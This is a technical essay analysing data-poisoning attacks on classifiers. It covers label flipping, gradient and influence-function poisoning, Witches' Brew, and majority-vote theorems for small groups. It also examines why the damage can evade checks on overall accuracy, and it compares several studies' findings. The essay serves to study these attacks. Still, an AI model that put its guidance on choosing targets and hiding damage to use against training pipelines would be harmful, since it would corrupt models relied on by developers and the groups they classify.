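The method uses *gradients*. The gradient of the loss on an example shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. Let g_p be the gradient on the poisoned examples, and g_a the gradient on members of the group that carry the attacker's wrong label. One training step of size η on the poisoned examples changes the parameters by −η g_p, so

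Change in loss on the wrongly labelled group members ≈ −η (g_a · g_p)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The larger this product, the more a step of training moves the model towards giving the group the wrong label. The attacker starts with flipped examples and makes 50 small changes to their pixels, each of which increases the product. Jagielski and colleagues call this *gradient optimization*. (They describe the aim as raising the loss on the target examples, but their formula lowers it, so it works as intended only if those examples carry the wrong label.)

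A more accurate but slower method uses *influence functions*, which estimate how changing one training example would affect the finished model rather than a single training step. They account for the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to attack a classifier that tells dogs from fish. They separately attacked each of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Changing one of the 1,800 training images, too slightly for a person to notice, reversed the prediction for 57% of these test images. Changing ten training images per attack reversed all but one.

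Jagielski and colleagues tried both methods on ten UTKFace groups, with only the last layer of VGG-16 retrained:

| Method | Target damage, r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels only | 3.2 | 8.4 | 12.2 | |
| Gradient optimization | 4.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 | about 40 seconds |
| Influence functions | 23.8 | 38.6 | 35.2 | 5.4 hours |

The attacker did about twice as much damage using influence functions at r = 0.5 as by flipping labels alone at r = 2, with a quarter as many poisoned examples. But using influence functions took nearly 500 times as long as gradient optimization.

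Neither method worked well when Jagielski and colleagues retrained the whole network. Gradient optimization did less damage than flipped labels alone, and influence functions were too slow to finish. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that influence estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones. Gradient optimization uses a rougher version of the same estimate, so it may fail for the same reason.

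### Choosing targets from one cluster

Clusters can also help an attacker change the predictions for a fixed set of known images. Koh and Liang altered one training image to attack 30 photographs of the same dog, and the model misclassified 16 of them. Jagielski and colleagues repeated the attack with photographs from another dataset. They chose ten sets of 30 dogs at random and ten sets that each came from a single cluster, and altered one training image per set.

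In the five most successful attacks of each kind, the model misclassified 60% of the dogs from clusters and 24% of those chosen at random. The best attack of each kind succeeded on all 30 photographs, so the other four averaged 50% for clusters and 5% for random sets. Complete success took 250 rounds of optimization with clusters and 380 with random sets, but given these averages, only one random set can have been completely misclassified. The difference in misclassification rates is therefore better evidence than the difference in speed that clusters are easier to attack.

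They ran a similar test with an attack that leaves the labels correct. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) takes training images from the class that the attacker wants the model to predict and changes their pixels so slightly that a person would still give them the same label. As in gradient optimization, the attacker tries to align the gradient on the altered images with the gradient on the target image under its wrong label, matching only their direction and not their size.

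The attack gets harder as the number of targets grows. Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and succeeded on a single target 90% of the time. The success rate per target was 65% with two targets and 36% with four. They explain that randomly chosen targets have little in common, so the attacker must match several different gradients with the same number of altered images. Targets from one cluster should have more similar gradients, so a change that helps with one is more likely to help with the rest.

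Jagielski and colleagues ran 24 attacks on sets of 30 images from one cluster and 24 on random sets of 30 from one class, altering 500 training images each time. The average success rate was 86% higher for clusters (13.4%) than for random sets (7.2%), a difference of about two images out of 30.

A few attacks account for the whole improvement. The ten most successful cluster attacks averaged 26.4% and the ten most successful random-set attacks averaged 11.4%, which implies that the other 14 of each kind averaged about 4%. The best cluster reached 95.1%, while the best random set reached 30%. Without the best attack of each kind, the improvement falls from 86% to about 59%. An attacker who can choose among many clusters may find one where the attack succeeds on nearly every target, but a cluster picked at random will often be no better than a random set.

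## Why a small group can need fewer poisoned examples

The number of poisoned examples needed to attack a group depends on which training labels affect the model's predictions for it. The simplest case is a *locally dependent learner*, whose prediction for a group depends only on the training labels in that group. If such a learner gives the whole group a single label and minimizes training errors, it chooses the group's most common label, as an SRNN with frozen centroids does. The attacker then only needs to make the label they want the most common one in the group.

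### The price of a majority

Suppose a group has m clean examples, all with the correct label. Adding m examples with a wrong label produces a tie, so the attacker needs m + 1 for a majority. For a group of 50, the attacker must either add 51 examples or relabel 26 existing ones.

An attacker needs fewer poisoned examples if some of the group's labels are already wrong. If 45 examples have the correct label and 5 share the same wrong one, the correct label leads by 40, so adding 41 examples with that wrong label puts it in the majority.

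None of these figures depends on the size of the dataset. A pure group of 50 takes 51 added examples whether the training set has 10,000 examples or 10 million, although 51 is 0.51% of the smaller set and only about 0.0005% of the larger one. This assumes that the extra data come from outside the group. If the developer collects more data with the same mix, the group grows in proportion, and so does the number of poisoned examples needed. The attack difficulty then stays at roughly w for adding examples and w/2 for relabelling them.

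As with frozen centroids, a small group is cheap to capture but yields no more errors per flip than a large one.

### The theorem for k groups

Jagielski and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for two labels, 0 and 1. In their model, every example belongs to exactly one of k groups. The learner can tell which group an example belongs to but doesn't know how common each group is. Each group has its own probability of producing a 1, so labels can be noisy.

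The theorem states that for any training set of n examples, an attacker can add at most n/k examples and make every locally dependent learner that minimizes training errors return a different classifier more than half the time. The proof is short:

1. The sizes of the k groups add up to n, so they can't all be larger than n/k. The smallest group therefore has m ≤ n/k examples.
2. The attacker copies every example in that group and gives each copy the opposite label.
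3. The group now has m examples with each label, whatever mix it started with.
4. The learner decides each group separately, so its predictions for the other groups stay the same.

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the learner must now switch the group's label, but a tie doesn't force it to. A learner that resolves ties in favour of 0 will keep predicting 0 if that was the original label, and one that breaks ties by a coin toss will keep the original label exactly half the time, not less. One more wrong label breaks the tie, so a safe bound is n/k + 1. The correction matters only if the smallest group is pure and has almost exactly n/k examples, because otherwise n/k poisoned examples are enough for an outright majority.

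Even an exact tie between clean and poisoned labels prevents the learner from labeling a group reliably. If the group has m labels of each kind, the attacker could have added either the 1s or the 0s. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it behaves the same way, and in at least one case it will be wrong at least half the time.

The bound falls as the number of groups rises. In a training set of 25,000 examples with 100 groups, adding 251 examples, about 1% of the data, is always enough to capture the smallest group. But the theorem covers only the smallest group, and an attacker who wants to capture a particular group may need many more examples.

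### When one group is much smaller than the rest

The n/k bound is higher than necessary when the groups differ in size. Jagielski and colleagues give an example with n = 1,000 examples, k = 5 groups and a smallest group that makes up 1% of the population (w = 0.01). The bound is 1,000/5 = 200 added examples, although a random training set will contain only about ten members of the smallest group.

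The exact number varies from one training set to the next, and an attacker who can't see the training set has to allow for that. The second half of the theorem says that fewer than 2wn examples are enough with high probability. In this case 2wn is 20, so the attack works unless the group happens to have more than twice its expected number of members. (If it has exactly 20, all correctly labelled, the attacker again needs one more to break the tie.)

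Jagielski and colleagues put the probability of success at 99.3%. They get this from a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often a sum of independent random events lands far above its average. However, the formula in their proof is not the standard one. For a group that reaches twice its expected size, the standard form gives a limit of exp(−wn/3), while theirs gives exp(−wn/2). The difference can be checked against the exact binomial probability:

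| Calculation | Chance of more than 20 members | Chance of 20 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula, exp(−wn/2) | at most 0.7% | at least 99.3% |
| Standard Chernoff bound, exp(−wn/3) | at most 3.6% | at least 96.4% |
| Exact binomial probability | 0.15% | 99.85% |

The 99.3% figure is therefore correct for this example, but the standard bound guarantees only 96.4%. The published formula fails for larger groups. If the group's expected size is 40 and w is still 1%, the true chance of more than 80 members is about three times the formula's limit. Both probabilities are below one in a hundred million, so the error has no practical effect on the argument.

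### Any group, and learners that are only nearly local

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to an attacker who relabels existing examples instead of adding new ones, and who can choose any group rather than only the smallest.

They also loosen the definition of local dependence. Over many training runs on the same data, the model predicts 1 for a particular training example with some frequency, and for new examples drawn at random from that example's group with another. A learner is nearly local if these two frequencies never differ by more than some small amount d. For example, if the model predicts 1 for a training example in 90% of runs and for random members of its group 85% of the time, the difference is 0.05.

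This definition requires consistent predictions within a group, but it doesn't require the model to ignore other groups. A model that predicts 0 for everything meets the definition perfectly (d = 0), and no attacker could change its predictions. The majority vote comes from a further assumption, that the learner minimizes its training errors.

Gupta and colleagues prove their theorem only for d = 0. They state that flipping 2wn labels in a group causes misclassification with probability at least 1 − exp(−9wn/5). For small positive d, they argue informally that the attack should still work, because the group still strongly influences each prediction. They don't calculate how many extra flips a given d would require.

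The figure of 2wn is also much higher than it needs to be. Gupta and colleagues get it by allowing for a group four times its expected size of wn, then flipping half of it. With n = 1,000 and w = 0.01, that means 20 flips, but the group usually has about ten members, so the attacker would run out of labels to flip halfway through. Six flips would be enough for a group of ten. The large allowance reduces the chance of failure to about one in 65 million.

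An attacker willing to accept more risk could plan for a group of twice the expected size. Just over wn flips would then be enough with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/3), which is again 96.4% in this example. This number of flips matches the simple calculation, in which relabelling takes about half as many examples as adding.

### Why accurate models rely on a few examples

A developer could try to protect small groups by training a model that ignores labels with little support from other examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why this would make the model less accurate even without an attack.

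In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of many groups. Photographs of birds, for instance, can be grouped by species, angle and background. A few groups are common, and many others, the *long tail*, are rare. The learning algorithm isn't told in advance how common each group is, and it often can't predict a group's label unless the training set includes at least one member. Many of the rare groups will appear exactly once in the training set.

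To get these single examples right, the learner has to memorize their labels. Feldman measures this by comparing a model trained on the full dataset with one trained without the example:

Memorization = P(correct training label with the example) − P(correct training label without it)

The value is high when the model reproduces a label that it couldn't have worked out from the rest of the data.

Whether memorizing a single example helps depends on how common its group is. If the group makes up about 1/n of the population, memorizing the example's label can fix the model's predictions for the whole group and lower its overall error by about 1/n. If the group is far rarer, memorizing the label barely lowers the error. With only one example from the group, the learning algorithm can't distinguish these two cases.

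Feldman describes a population where half of all examples come from groups with frequency 1/n and the other half from groups with frequency 1/n². For a large n, about 27% of the groups that appear once are of the more common kind. If the learner ignores every group that appears only once to avoid the useless, rarer ones, it also loses these more common groups.

To calculate the loss, let a be the unknown frequency of a group. The average frequency of the groups that appear exactly once is

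c = E[a²(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[a(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is the average over the possible frequencies. The bottom line reflects the chance that a group appears exactly once, and the top line multiplies that chance by the group's frequency. Feldman proves that each single example the learner gets wrong raises its expected error by at least c above the lowest error that any learner could achieve.

The loss is large for a typical long-tailed distribution, such as a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, c is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. If there are ten equally common classes and the learner guesses on all the groups with only one example, this adds about 7 percentage points to the best possible error of about 15%.

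By the same reasoning, a learner should memorize the label of a group's only example even if it may be wrong, as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label. In a group with many examples, the other labels reveal the mistake. A learner that does well on rare groups therefore also reproduces wrong labels in them, which is what an attacker needs. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, notes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups during training.

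In the extreme case, a group has no clean examples, and a single poisoned example decides the label for the whole group. In the Zipf example, about 17% of new examples belong to groups that are missing from the training set. But each of these groups is very rare, so poisoning one has almost no effect on the model's overall error.

Feldman's argument also requires that what the model learns from one example carries over to the rest of its group. Later experiments by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang provide some support for this. In datasets of handwritten digits and photographs, they found unusual training images whose removal sharply lowered accuracy on a similar-looking test image but had little effect on other test images.

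More recent work is divided on how far to take the theory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether such results carry over to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorization can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, a developer who suppresses memorization to limit poisoning would lose more accuracy than Feldman's model implies.

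Gupta and colleagues use the link between memorization and rare groups to predict that large models will be easier to poison, arguing that these models memorize more and are therefore more locally dependent. But a model that memorizes every label can't satisfy their own definition of local dependence. Suppose an attacker flips some labels in a group, so that one training example has the label 0 and another has the label 1. A model that memorizes both predicts 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The share of new group members it labels 1 must differ from one of these two predictions by at least a half, so d can't be small. Such a model might classify new members by the closest training example, in which case the damage would rise gradually with the number of flips instead of jumping once the attacker has a majority.

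### Why the damage is hard to notice

Attacking a small group also has little effect on overall accuracy, which is the figure developers usually watch. If the attack doesn't reduce accuracy outside the group, overall accuracy falls by at most w, even if the model gets every member of the group wrong.

Whether a developer would notice depends on the size of the test set. If the model's accuracy is A and the test set has T examples, measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(A(1 − A)/T). For a fall of w to be at least two standard deviations, the developer needs

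T ≥ 4A(1 − A)/w²

At an accuracy of 87.6%, detecting a fall of 2.7 points takes about 600 test examples, while detecting a fall of 0.27 points takes about 60,000. Detecting the same harm to a group one tenth the size thus takes a test set 100 times as large. Testing the old and new models on the same examples would reduce these numbers, but a larger test set doesn't remove the variation between training runs.

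The 2026 attack on vehicle-sound recognition made the model classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. Because trucks make up only about 3% of the data, misclassifying them can lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points. A developer with enough test recordings and stable training runs could still detect a drop of nearly that size, so the study goes too far in concluding that monitoring overall accuracy is provably insufficient, whatever the model or attack.

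The study's 48 flips probably also did not do all of this damage. If the model had classified trucks by a majority vote among the trucks in the training set, the attacker would have needed 92 flips. The model may not be locally dependent, in which case thousands of correctly labelled cars that sound like trucks could have helped the attacker. Alternatively, the clean model may already have classified many trucks as cars. The 95.7% error rate was measured after the attack, so it equals the target damage only if the clean model made no such errors.

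People find cars and trucks hard to tell apart by sound. In *Improved Vehicle Sub-type Classification for Acoustic Traffic Monitoring* (2023), 20 untrained listeners each heard 20 clips from a different collection of traffic recordings. They identified 95% of the cars correctly but called 61% of the trucks cars. If the clean model in the 2026 study had made the same mistake on 60% of trucks, the target damage would have been about 36 points and overall accuracy would have fallen by about 1 point. At 90%, the damage would have been about 6 points and the fall less than 0.2, which fits better with an overall accuracy that didn't visibly change.

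A second experiment in the same study also fits this explanation. It added a backdoor trigger to the recordings, but the model called trucks cars just as often without the trigger as with it. The study attributes this to the small size of the truck class, which made the trigger redundant. But the same result would appear if the model had already been calling most trucks cars before it was poisoned. Comparing the clean and poisoned models' error rates on trucks alone would show how much damage the 48 flips did.

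## Whether group size predicts how hard a group is to poison

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) attacked about 15,000 groups and found that difficulty did not rise in proportion to a group's share of the data. It should do so if a model labels each group by majority vote, but difficulty depended instead on how much worse a model has to fit the rest of the data to misclassify the group. Gupta and colleagues, who mostly attacked neural networks, did find an effect of size, but the smallest groups suffered the least damage. The two studies measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

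### Steering a model towards a target

Rose and colleagues wanted to estimate how vulnerable each group is to the best possible attack, so they used a stronger attack than label flipping, the model-targeted attack that Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. The attacker can add examples with any features and any label, and knows both the training data and the training procedure, which few outsiders would.

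The attacker first builds a *target model* that already makes the desired errors, for example by training on many copies of flipped examples. The developer never receives those copies. The attacker then looks for a smaller set of poisoned examples that leads to a similar model:

1. The attacker trains a model on the clean data and any poisoned examples chosen so far.
2. The attacker searches for the example on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
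3. The attacker adds that example to the training set.
4. The attacker repeats these steps until the model misclassifies enough of the group.

Rose and colleagues attacked linear support vector machines (SVMs). A linear SVM multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. With labels +1 and −1, its loss on an example is

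Loss = max(0, 1 − label × total)

The loss is zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary, 1 for an example on the boundary, and higher the further an example is on the wrong side.

Suya and colleagues compared their model-targeted attack with label flipping on three clusters from the UCI Adult census data. Their attack reduced a linear SVM's accuracy on each cluster to zero with about 1,200 to 1,300 added examples. The same number of label-flipped examples left accuracies of 31.4%, 2.8% and 15.5%. The gap may be small because most of the census features are binary, which leaves the attacker little to optimize.

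### Loss difference

Let f be the clean model, h the target model and L a model's total loss on the clean training data. Then

Loss difference = L(h) − L(f)

The loss difference shows how much worse the target model fits the clean data. It also sets a minimum on the number of poisoned examples. For training to prefer h to f, h must have the lower total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. On the clean data alone, h is behind by the loss difference. If M is the most by which f's loss on any single allowed example can exceed h's, then p poisoned examples can make up at most p × M, so

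p ≥ (L(h) − L(f)) / M

The published version also accounts for the penalty that SVM training puts on large weights. On three Adult clusters, the attack used only 12% to 16% more examples than the minimum this kind of bound gives for producing the same models. For the first cluster, it used 1,866 examples, compared with a minimum of about 1,667.

Suya and colleagues also prove that the attack gets as close to the target model as the attacker likes. After T additions, no example's loss under the poisoned model exceeds its loss under the target by more than

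(L(h) − L(f) + R(T)) / (γ × T)

where γ is a constant for the chosen target and R(T) grows only about as fast as the logarithm of T. A smaller loss difference therefore means that fewer examples are enough to get equally close.

One experiment compared two target models for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, both with an accuracy of about 89%. The attack needed 5,810 poisoning examples to get close to the model with a total loss of 4,941 on the clean data, and 2,432 to get close to the model with a loss of 3,233.

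The choice of target model matters just as much for a single group. In one of Rose and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the attack needed 87 poisoned examples to make the SVM misclassify half of a group. It needed 647 to do the same when the target model fitted the clean data worse. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article that Rose, Suya and Evans presented in 2022, explains why. An efficient target model tilts the boundary so that it misclassifies the group and little else. A poor one might shift the whole boundary sideways, which misclassifies many examples outside the group. The attacker then wastes poisoned examples on reproducing those unrelated errors.

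Rose and colleagues call the effect of these other examples "resistance". Every correctly labelled example that the target model would get wrong adds to the loss difference that the attacker has to outweigh.

### Fifteen thousand attacks on linear models

Rose and colleagues define attack difficulty as the smallest number of poisoned examples that makes the model misclassify at least half of the group, divided by the size of the clean training set. They first required the model to misclassify the whole group, but a few outliers often determined the result.

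The synthetic data consisted of points with two features and two classes. The distance between the classes took 13 values and the share of randomly assigned labels took 11, with ten datasets for each combination, or 1,430 in all. K-means divided each dataset into 16 clusters, and the negatively labeled points in each cluster formed a group. The clean model already misclassified at least half the points in 9,591 of the 21,908 nonempty groups. The other 12,317 needed poisoning.

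The UCI Adult experiment used 15,682 training examples, half from each income class. Each group contained people earning $50,000 or less who shared a combination of up to three recorded attributes, such as sex, occupation and marital status. This gave 4,338 groups, of which 2,736 needed poisoning.

They attacked each group using several target models that misclassified between 50% and 100% of the group. They then ran a second round with the resulting models as targets, and recorded the attack that used the fewest poisoning examples. The second round improved on the first for about 30% of the synthetic groups but for only three of the Adult groups. A rival method, the KKT attack, never gave the best result.

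Groups were much harder to poison when the clean model could separate the two classes well. In one poorly separated dataset, the hardest group took 70 poisoned examples, or 3.5% of the 2,000 in the training set. In a well-separated one, the four groups that Rose and colleagues picked out took from just over 5% to just under 36%. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for attacks on overall accuracy. Linear models resist these attacks when the classes are far apart and vary little, provided the attacker can't add very extreme examples. But high clean accuracy isn't enough. When they removed the emails closest to the boundary from a spam dataset, it had the lowest clean error of the seven datasets they compared, yet adding 3% poison still raised the error by more than 30 points.

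In well-separated data, a group's position affected how hard it was to attack. The interactive article shows a group at the edge of its class that was easy to attack and one in the middle that required more than 800 poisoned examples. Any straight line that cuts off the middle group also cuts off many of its neighbours.

Rose and colleagues then compared difficulty with four properties of a group: its size, the clean model's accuracy on it, the clean model's loss on it, and the loss difference for the best target model they had. Only the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty, in both the synthetic data and UCI Adult.

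Two Adult groups show how little size can matter. Both consist of women in clerical jobs who earn $50,000 or less, and the clean model classifies all of them correctly. The census lists one group as "not in family" and the other as "unmarried". They make up 1.3% and 1.1% of the training data, but their attack difficulties are 0.07 and 0.02. The first attack used about 1,100 poisoned examples, more than five per member. The second used about 310, fewer than two per member. Majority voting would have taken about one per member for either group.

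The article's other comparison is less helpful because group size could explain the difference. Attacking people who had never married took 1,490 poisoned examples and attacking divorced craft-repair workers took 281, but the first description covers far more people.

The labels of similar people explain some of the variation. For each Adult group, Rose and colleagues looked at everyone with the same attributes, including those who earn more than $50,000. Among groups of similar size, attacks tended to be easier where a larger share of these people had high incomes. The high earners' correct labels already pull the model towards the prediction the attacker wants, much as a cluster with mixed labels takes fewer flips to capture than a pure one. However, difficulty still varied widely among groups where this share was between 20% and 30%.

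### How far the result goes

The correlation with loss difference is partly a result of the method. In theory, the number of poisoned examples the attack needs depends on the loss difference, and Rose and colleagues calculated the loss difference from the same kind of target models that they gave to the attack. A better way of finding target models could change how hard some groups are to poison. A better way of choosing poisoned examples for the same targets would help much less, because for most groups the number used was already close to the minimum for at least one of the target models.

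The large number of attacks also makes the lack of a correlation with size look like stronger evidence than it is. The Adult groups overlap heavily, because one person can belong to dozens of them. A group needed only to appear in both the training and test sets, so some may have had just one or two test members, and a single prediction could decide when the attack had succeeded. Rose and colleagues also excluded every group that the clean model already mostly misclassified. If small groups are more likely to be misclassified this way, the exclusion removes many of the most vulnerable ones.

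They tested each property on its own, and they note that size might still matter in combination with others. The minimum number of poisoned examples suggests how. The loss difference has two parts:

Loss difference = (m × u) + C

Here m is the number of clean examples in the group, u is the average amount by which the target model raises their loss, and C is the total rise in loss on everything outside the group. Group size affects the first part directly, but if C is large and varies a lot between groups, it can hide the effect of m.

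For a locally dependent learner, C is zero because the group's label can change without affecting any other prediction. If the loss is the number of errors, misclassifying a pure group adds one error per member (u = 1), and each poisoned example can offset one error (M = 1). The attacker then needs at least m poisoned examples, the same number needed to tie a majority vote. The majority-vote result is therefore the special case in which changing the group's label adds no loss outside the group.

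### Larger groups suffered more in neural networks

Gupta and colleagues used annotations to define every group in their three datasets. They divided UCI Adult by ethnicity, gender and education. They divided CivilComments, a collection of internet comments labelled toxic or nontoxic, by that label and by the people or religion mentioned. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model predicts gender, and the groups are based on hair colour, age, skin tone, weight and whether the person has a beard.

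| Dataset | Training examples | Groups tested | Smallest group | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 32,561 | 63 | at least 100 | |
| CivilComments | 269,037 | 32 | 29 | 31,282 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 9 | 226 | 60,026 |

The attacker relabels randomly chosen members of the group. Gupta and colleagues used poison ratios (r) of 1 and 2, plus 4 for CelebA, and measured target damage across 1,626 attacks.

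The analysis of individual groups covers CivilComments and CelebA. The smallest groups had an average target damage of only 4 percentage points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA. Above some threshold, damage rose with group size. At r = 2, average damage was 48 points for a CivilComments group with 314 training examples and 79 points for one with 5,541. The choice of model made the most difference for medium-sized groups, while the largest groups had high damage with every model.

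These results contradict simple majority voting. Every CivilComments group is pure, because toxicity is part of its definition. At r = 2, two thirds of the labels are wrong, so a locally dependent learner would misclassify a whole group, whether it had 29 members or 31,282. The CelebA groups are a less direct test, because they can contain both men and women. If half of a group are men and the attacker flips two thirds of all the labels at random, about half of the labels will still be "man".

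The CivilComments groups differ in label as well as size. The five smallest contain only toxic comments, and the nine largest contain only nontoxic ones. A model that already misses many toxic comments has less accuracy to lose on the toxic groups, which would limit the target damage. Accuracy on the smallest groups is also hard to measure. The test set is about half as large as the training set, so a group with 29 training comments has about 14 test comments, and each one changes the group's accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

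Gupta and colleagues conclude that poisoning small groups defined by annotations seems infeasible. But they tried only random relabelling, up to r = 2 on CivilComments and r = 4 on CelebA. An attacker who can add examples isn't limited by the number of labels in the group, and one who can choose the features may do better still. Their conclusion section also describes underrepresented groups as especially vulnerable, which doesn't fit the low damage they measured in the smallest groups.

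### Reconciling the results

Majority voting predicts something different for each study:

| | Rose and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker does | Adds examples with any features and label | Relabels members of the group |
| Held fixed | 50% error on the group | Poison ratio |
| Measured | Poisoned examples as a share of n | Target damage |
| Majority voting predicts | Difficulty rises in proportion to size | Damage is the same at every size |
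| Result | No clear link with size | Damage rises with size |

At a fixed ratio, a larger group receives more poison. For the CivilComments groups with 314 and 5,541 examples, r = 2 means flipping about 209 and 3,694 labels, or 0.08% and 1.4% of the training set. The attack on the larger group did about 1.6 times the damage with nearly 18 times as many flips. An attacker who could flip only 209 labels would probably do far more harm to the smaller group.

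An attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible might still prefer the larger group. If both groups are as common in new data as in the training set, attacking the smaller one causes about 0.7 errors per flip and attacking the larger one about 1.2. The earlier calculation for frozen centroids gave the same ordering, but the gap was tiny for groups of this size.

Suya and colleagues report that label flipping becomes less effective as the target group grows, and much less effective when the group is the whole population. This seems the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues found, but both can be true if Suya and colleagues compared attacks with similar numbers of poisoned examples. They give no figures for this comparison, so this explanation is uncertain.

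Resistance from outside the group can explain both main results. Suppose that misclassifying a group adds 2 to the loss on each member, and that each poisoned example can make up for at most 5. The outside loss C is 10 for groups at the edge of a class and 400 for groups in the middle. These made-up numbers give the following minimums:

| Position | Members (m) | Loss difference | Poisoned examples needed | Needed per member |
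|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 20 | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Edge | 200 | 410 | 82 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 20 | 440 | 88 | 4.4 |
| Middle | 200 | 800 | 160 | 0.8 |

Size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a group is to poison. The small group in the middle requires more poisoned examples than the edge group, which is ten times its size. If the attacker adds one poisoned example per member, the attack fails only on the small group in the middle, because that group needs more than it receives. A study that fixes the ratio could therefore find that small groups are harder to poison, even though a small group always requires fewer poisoned examples than a large one in the same position.

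This explanation assumes that C stays the same as a group grows, which neither study tested. It also fits linear models better than neural networks. A large network may be able to memorize the wrong labels one by one without applying them to new members of the group, and the training loss would then be a poor indicator of target damage. Gupta and colleagues suggest something similar, saying that the models fail to generalize the poisoned behaviour across small groups.

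How researchers define groups could also matter, since the effect of wrong labels probably spreads more easily within a cluster than among people who share a few annotations. Jagielski and colleagues did substantial damage to clusters of around 50 to 120 examples at r = 2, but these were the most damaged of many clusters, whereas Gupta and colleagues averaged over all their smallest groups. The definition also can't be the whole explanation, because Rose and colleagues found no link with size for either clusters or annotated groups.

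It isn't clear whether a group's number of examples or its share of the dataset matters, since the two rise together within any one dataset. Share alone can't predict damage across datasets. Gupta and colleagues report that a group with 3% of the training data could lose up to 80 points in the largest Adult model, but only about 35 on CivilComments and 25 on CelebA. They suggest that the Adult model can read the group's attributes directly, while the CelebA model has to infer them from pixels. The CivilComments figure is hard to reconcile with the average loss of 79 points for the group of 5,541 examples, which has about 2% of the data.

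The attack on vehicle-sound recognition is another exception. Dahme reports near-total failure on trucks at a poison ratio of only about 0.36. In the results table, the clean model calls trucks cars about 0% of the time, which suggests it was not already making this error but makes the unchanged overall accuracy even harder to explain. Even if the result is right, the group was an entire class, so there were no correctly labelled trucks outside it to counteract the poisoning.

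### Predicting the difficulty of a single target

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to predict how hard it is to change the prediction for one test example. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Nakshatra Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) use a measure close to loss difference. Their measure is the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels but misclassifies the test example. This equals the fewest errors on the original training labels that a linear classifier can make while misclassifying the test example. (The study of neural networks was led by a different Gupta, Isha Gupta.)

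Finding the exact minimum number of label flips is NP-complete, so the paper gives upper and lower bounds. The upper bound comes from adding many copies of the test example with the wrong label, training a classifier and counting its errors on the original data. On a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, the upper bound averaged 2,542 flips and the lower bound 87. Making the flips behind the upper bound produced the desired prediction only about a third of the time.

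Unlike loss difference, this count includes errors that the best linear classifier would make anyway. Those errors are the same for every test example in a dataset, so they don't affect how the examples rank. But they could explain why nearly 60% of the census examples have an upper limit of around 3% of the training set.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained a clean neural network 100 times and recorded how often it classified each CIFAR-10 test image correctly over the course of training. They then used the Witches' Brew method to attack the 50 most and 50 least consistently classified images in each class. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistently classified images and 94% of the time on the least.

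The model's confidence at the end of training didn't predict whether the attack would succeed. Similarly, Rose and colleagues found that the clean model's accuracy and loss on a group don't predict how hard the group is to poison. Consistency during training was also a weak predictor. When Xu and colleagues picked 200 aeroplane images at random, its correlation with the attack's success rate was only −0.14. Nor was it a reliable predictor on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. In one test, the attack succeeded more often on the most consistent images (66%) than on the least consistent (25%). Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting.

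They also measured how large a single training step would have to be to make the clean model misclassify an image. Like loss difference, this step size depends on how far the clean model is from one that makes the desired error. It distinguished images within the easy and hard sets better than consistency did.

Neither study attacked groups. Scores for individual examples can set a minimum for the amount of poisoning needed against a known group under the same kind of attack, since misclassifying half of its members must take at least as much poisoning as misclassifying the hardest member of that half alone. But the scores can't be added up, because one poisoned example may affect many similar members at once. Predicting the amount needed for a whole group would require knowing both how many members it has and how much their predictions change together.

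## How the type and size of the model change the damage

Suppose a training set consists of ten pure clusters of 100 examples, and an attacker can flip 51 labels. One learner gives each cluster its most common label. If the attacker spreads the flips evenly, each cluster gets five or six wrong labels and the learner makes no errors. If the attacker puts all 51 in one cluster, the learner misclassifies the whole cluster, which is 10% of the data.

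A one-nearest-neighbour model gives each new example the label of the closest training example. If every training example is equally likely to be the closest, about 5.1% of the predictions are wrong wherever the flips are. A model that takes a vote among the five closest examples falls in between:

| Learner | Overall error, flips spread evenly | Overall error, flips in one cluster |
|---|---|---|
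| Majority vote in each cluster | 0% | 10% |
| Five nearest neighbours | about 0.1% | about 5.2% |
| One nearest neighbour | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Concentrating label flips in one cluster raises overall error only if the model pools labels, basing each prediction on several nearby examples. An attacker who wants one group to fail benefits either way. Against the one-nearest-neighbour model, moving all the flips into one cluster raises that cluster's error from about 5% to 51%, while overall error stays the same.

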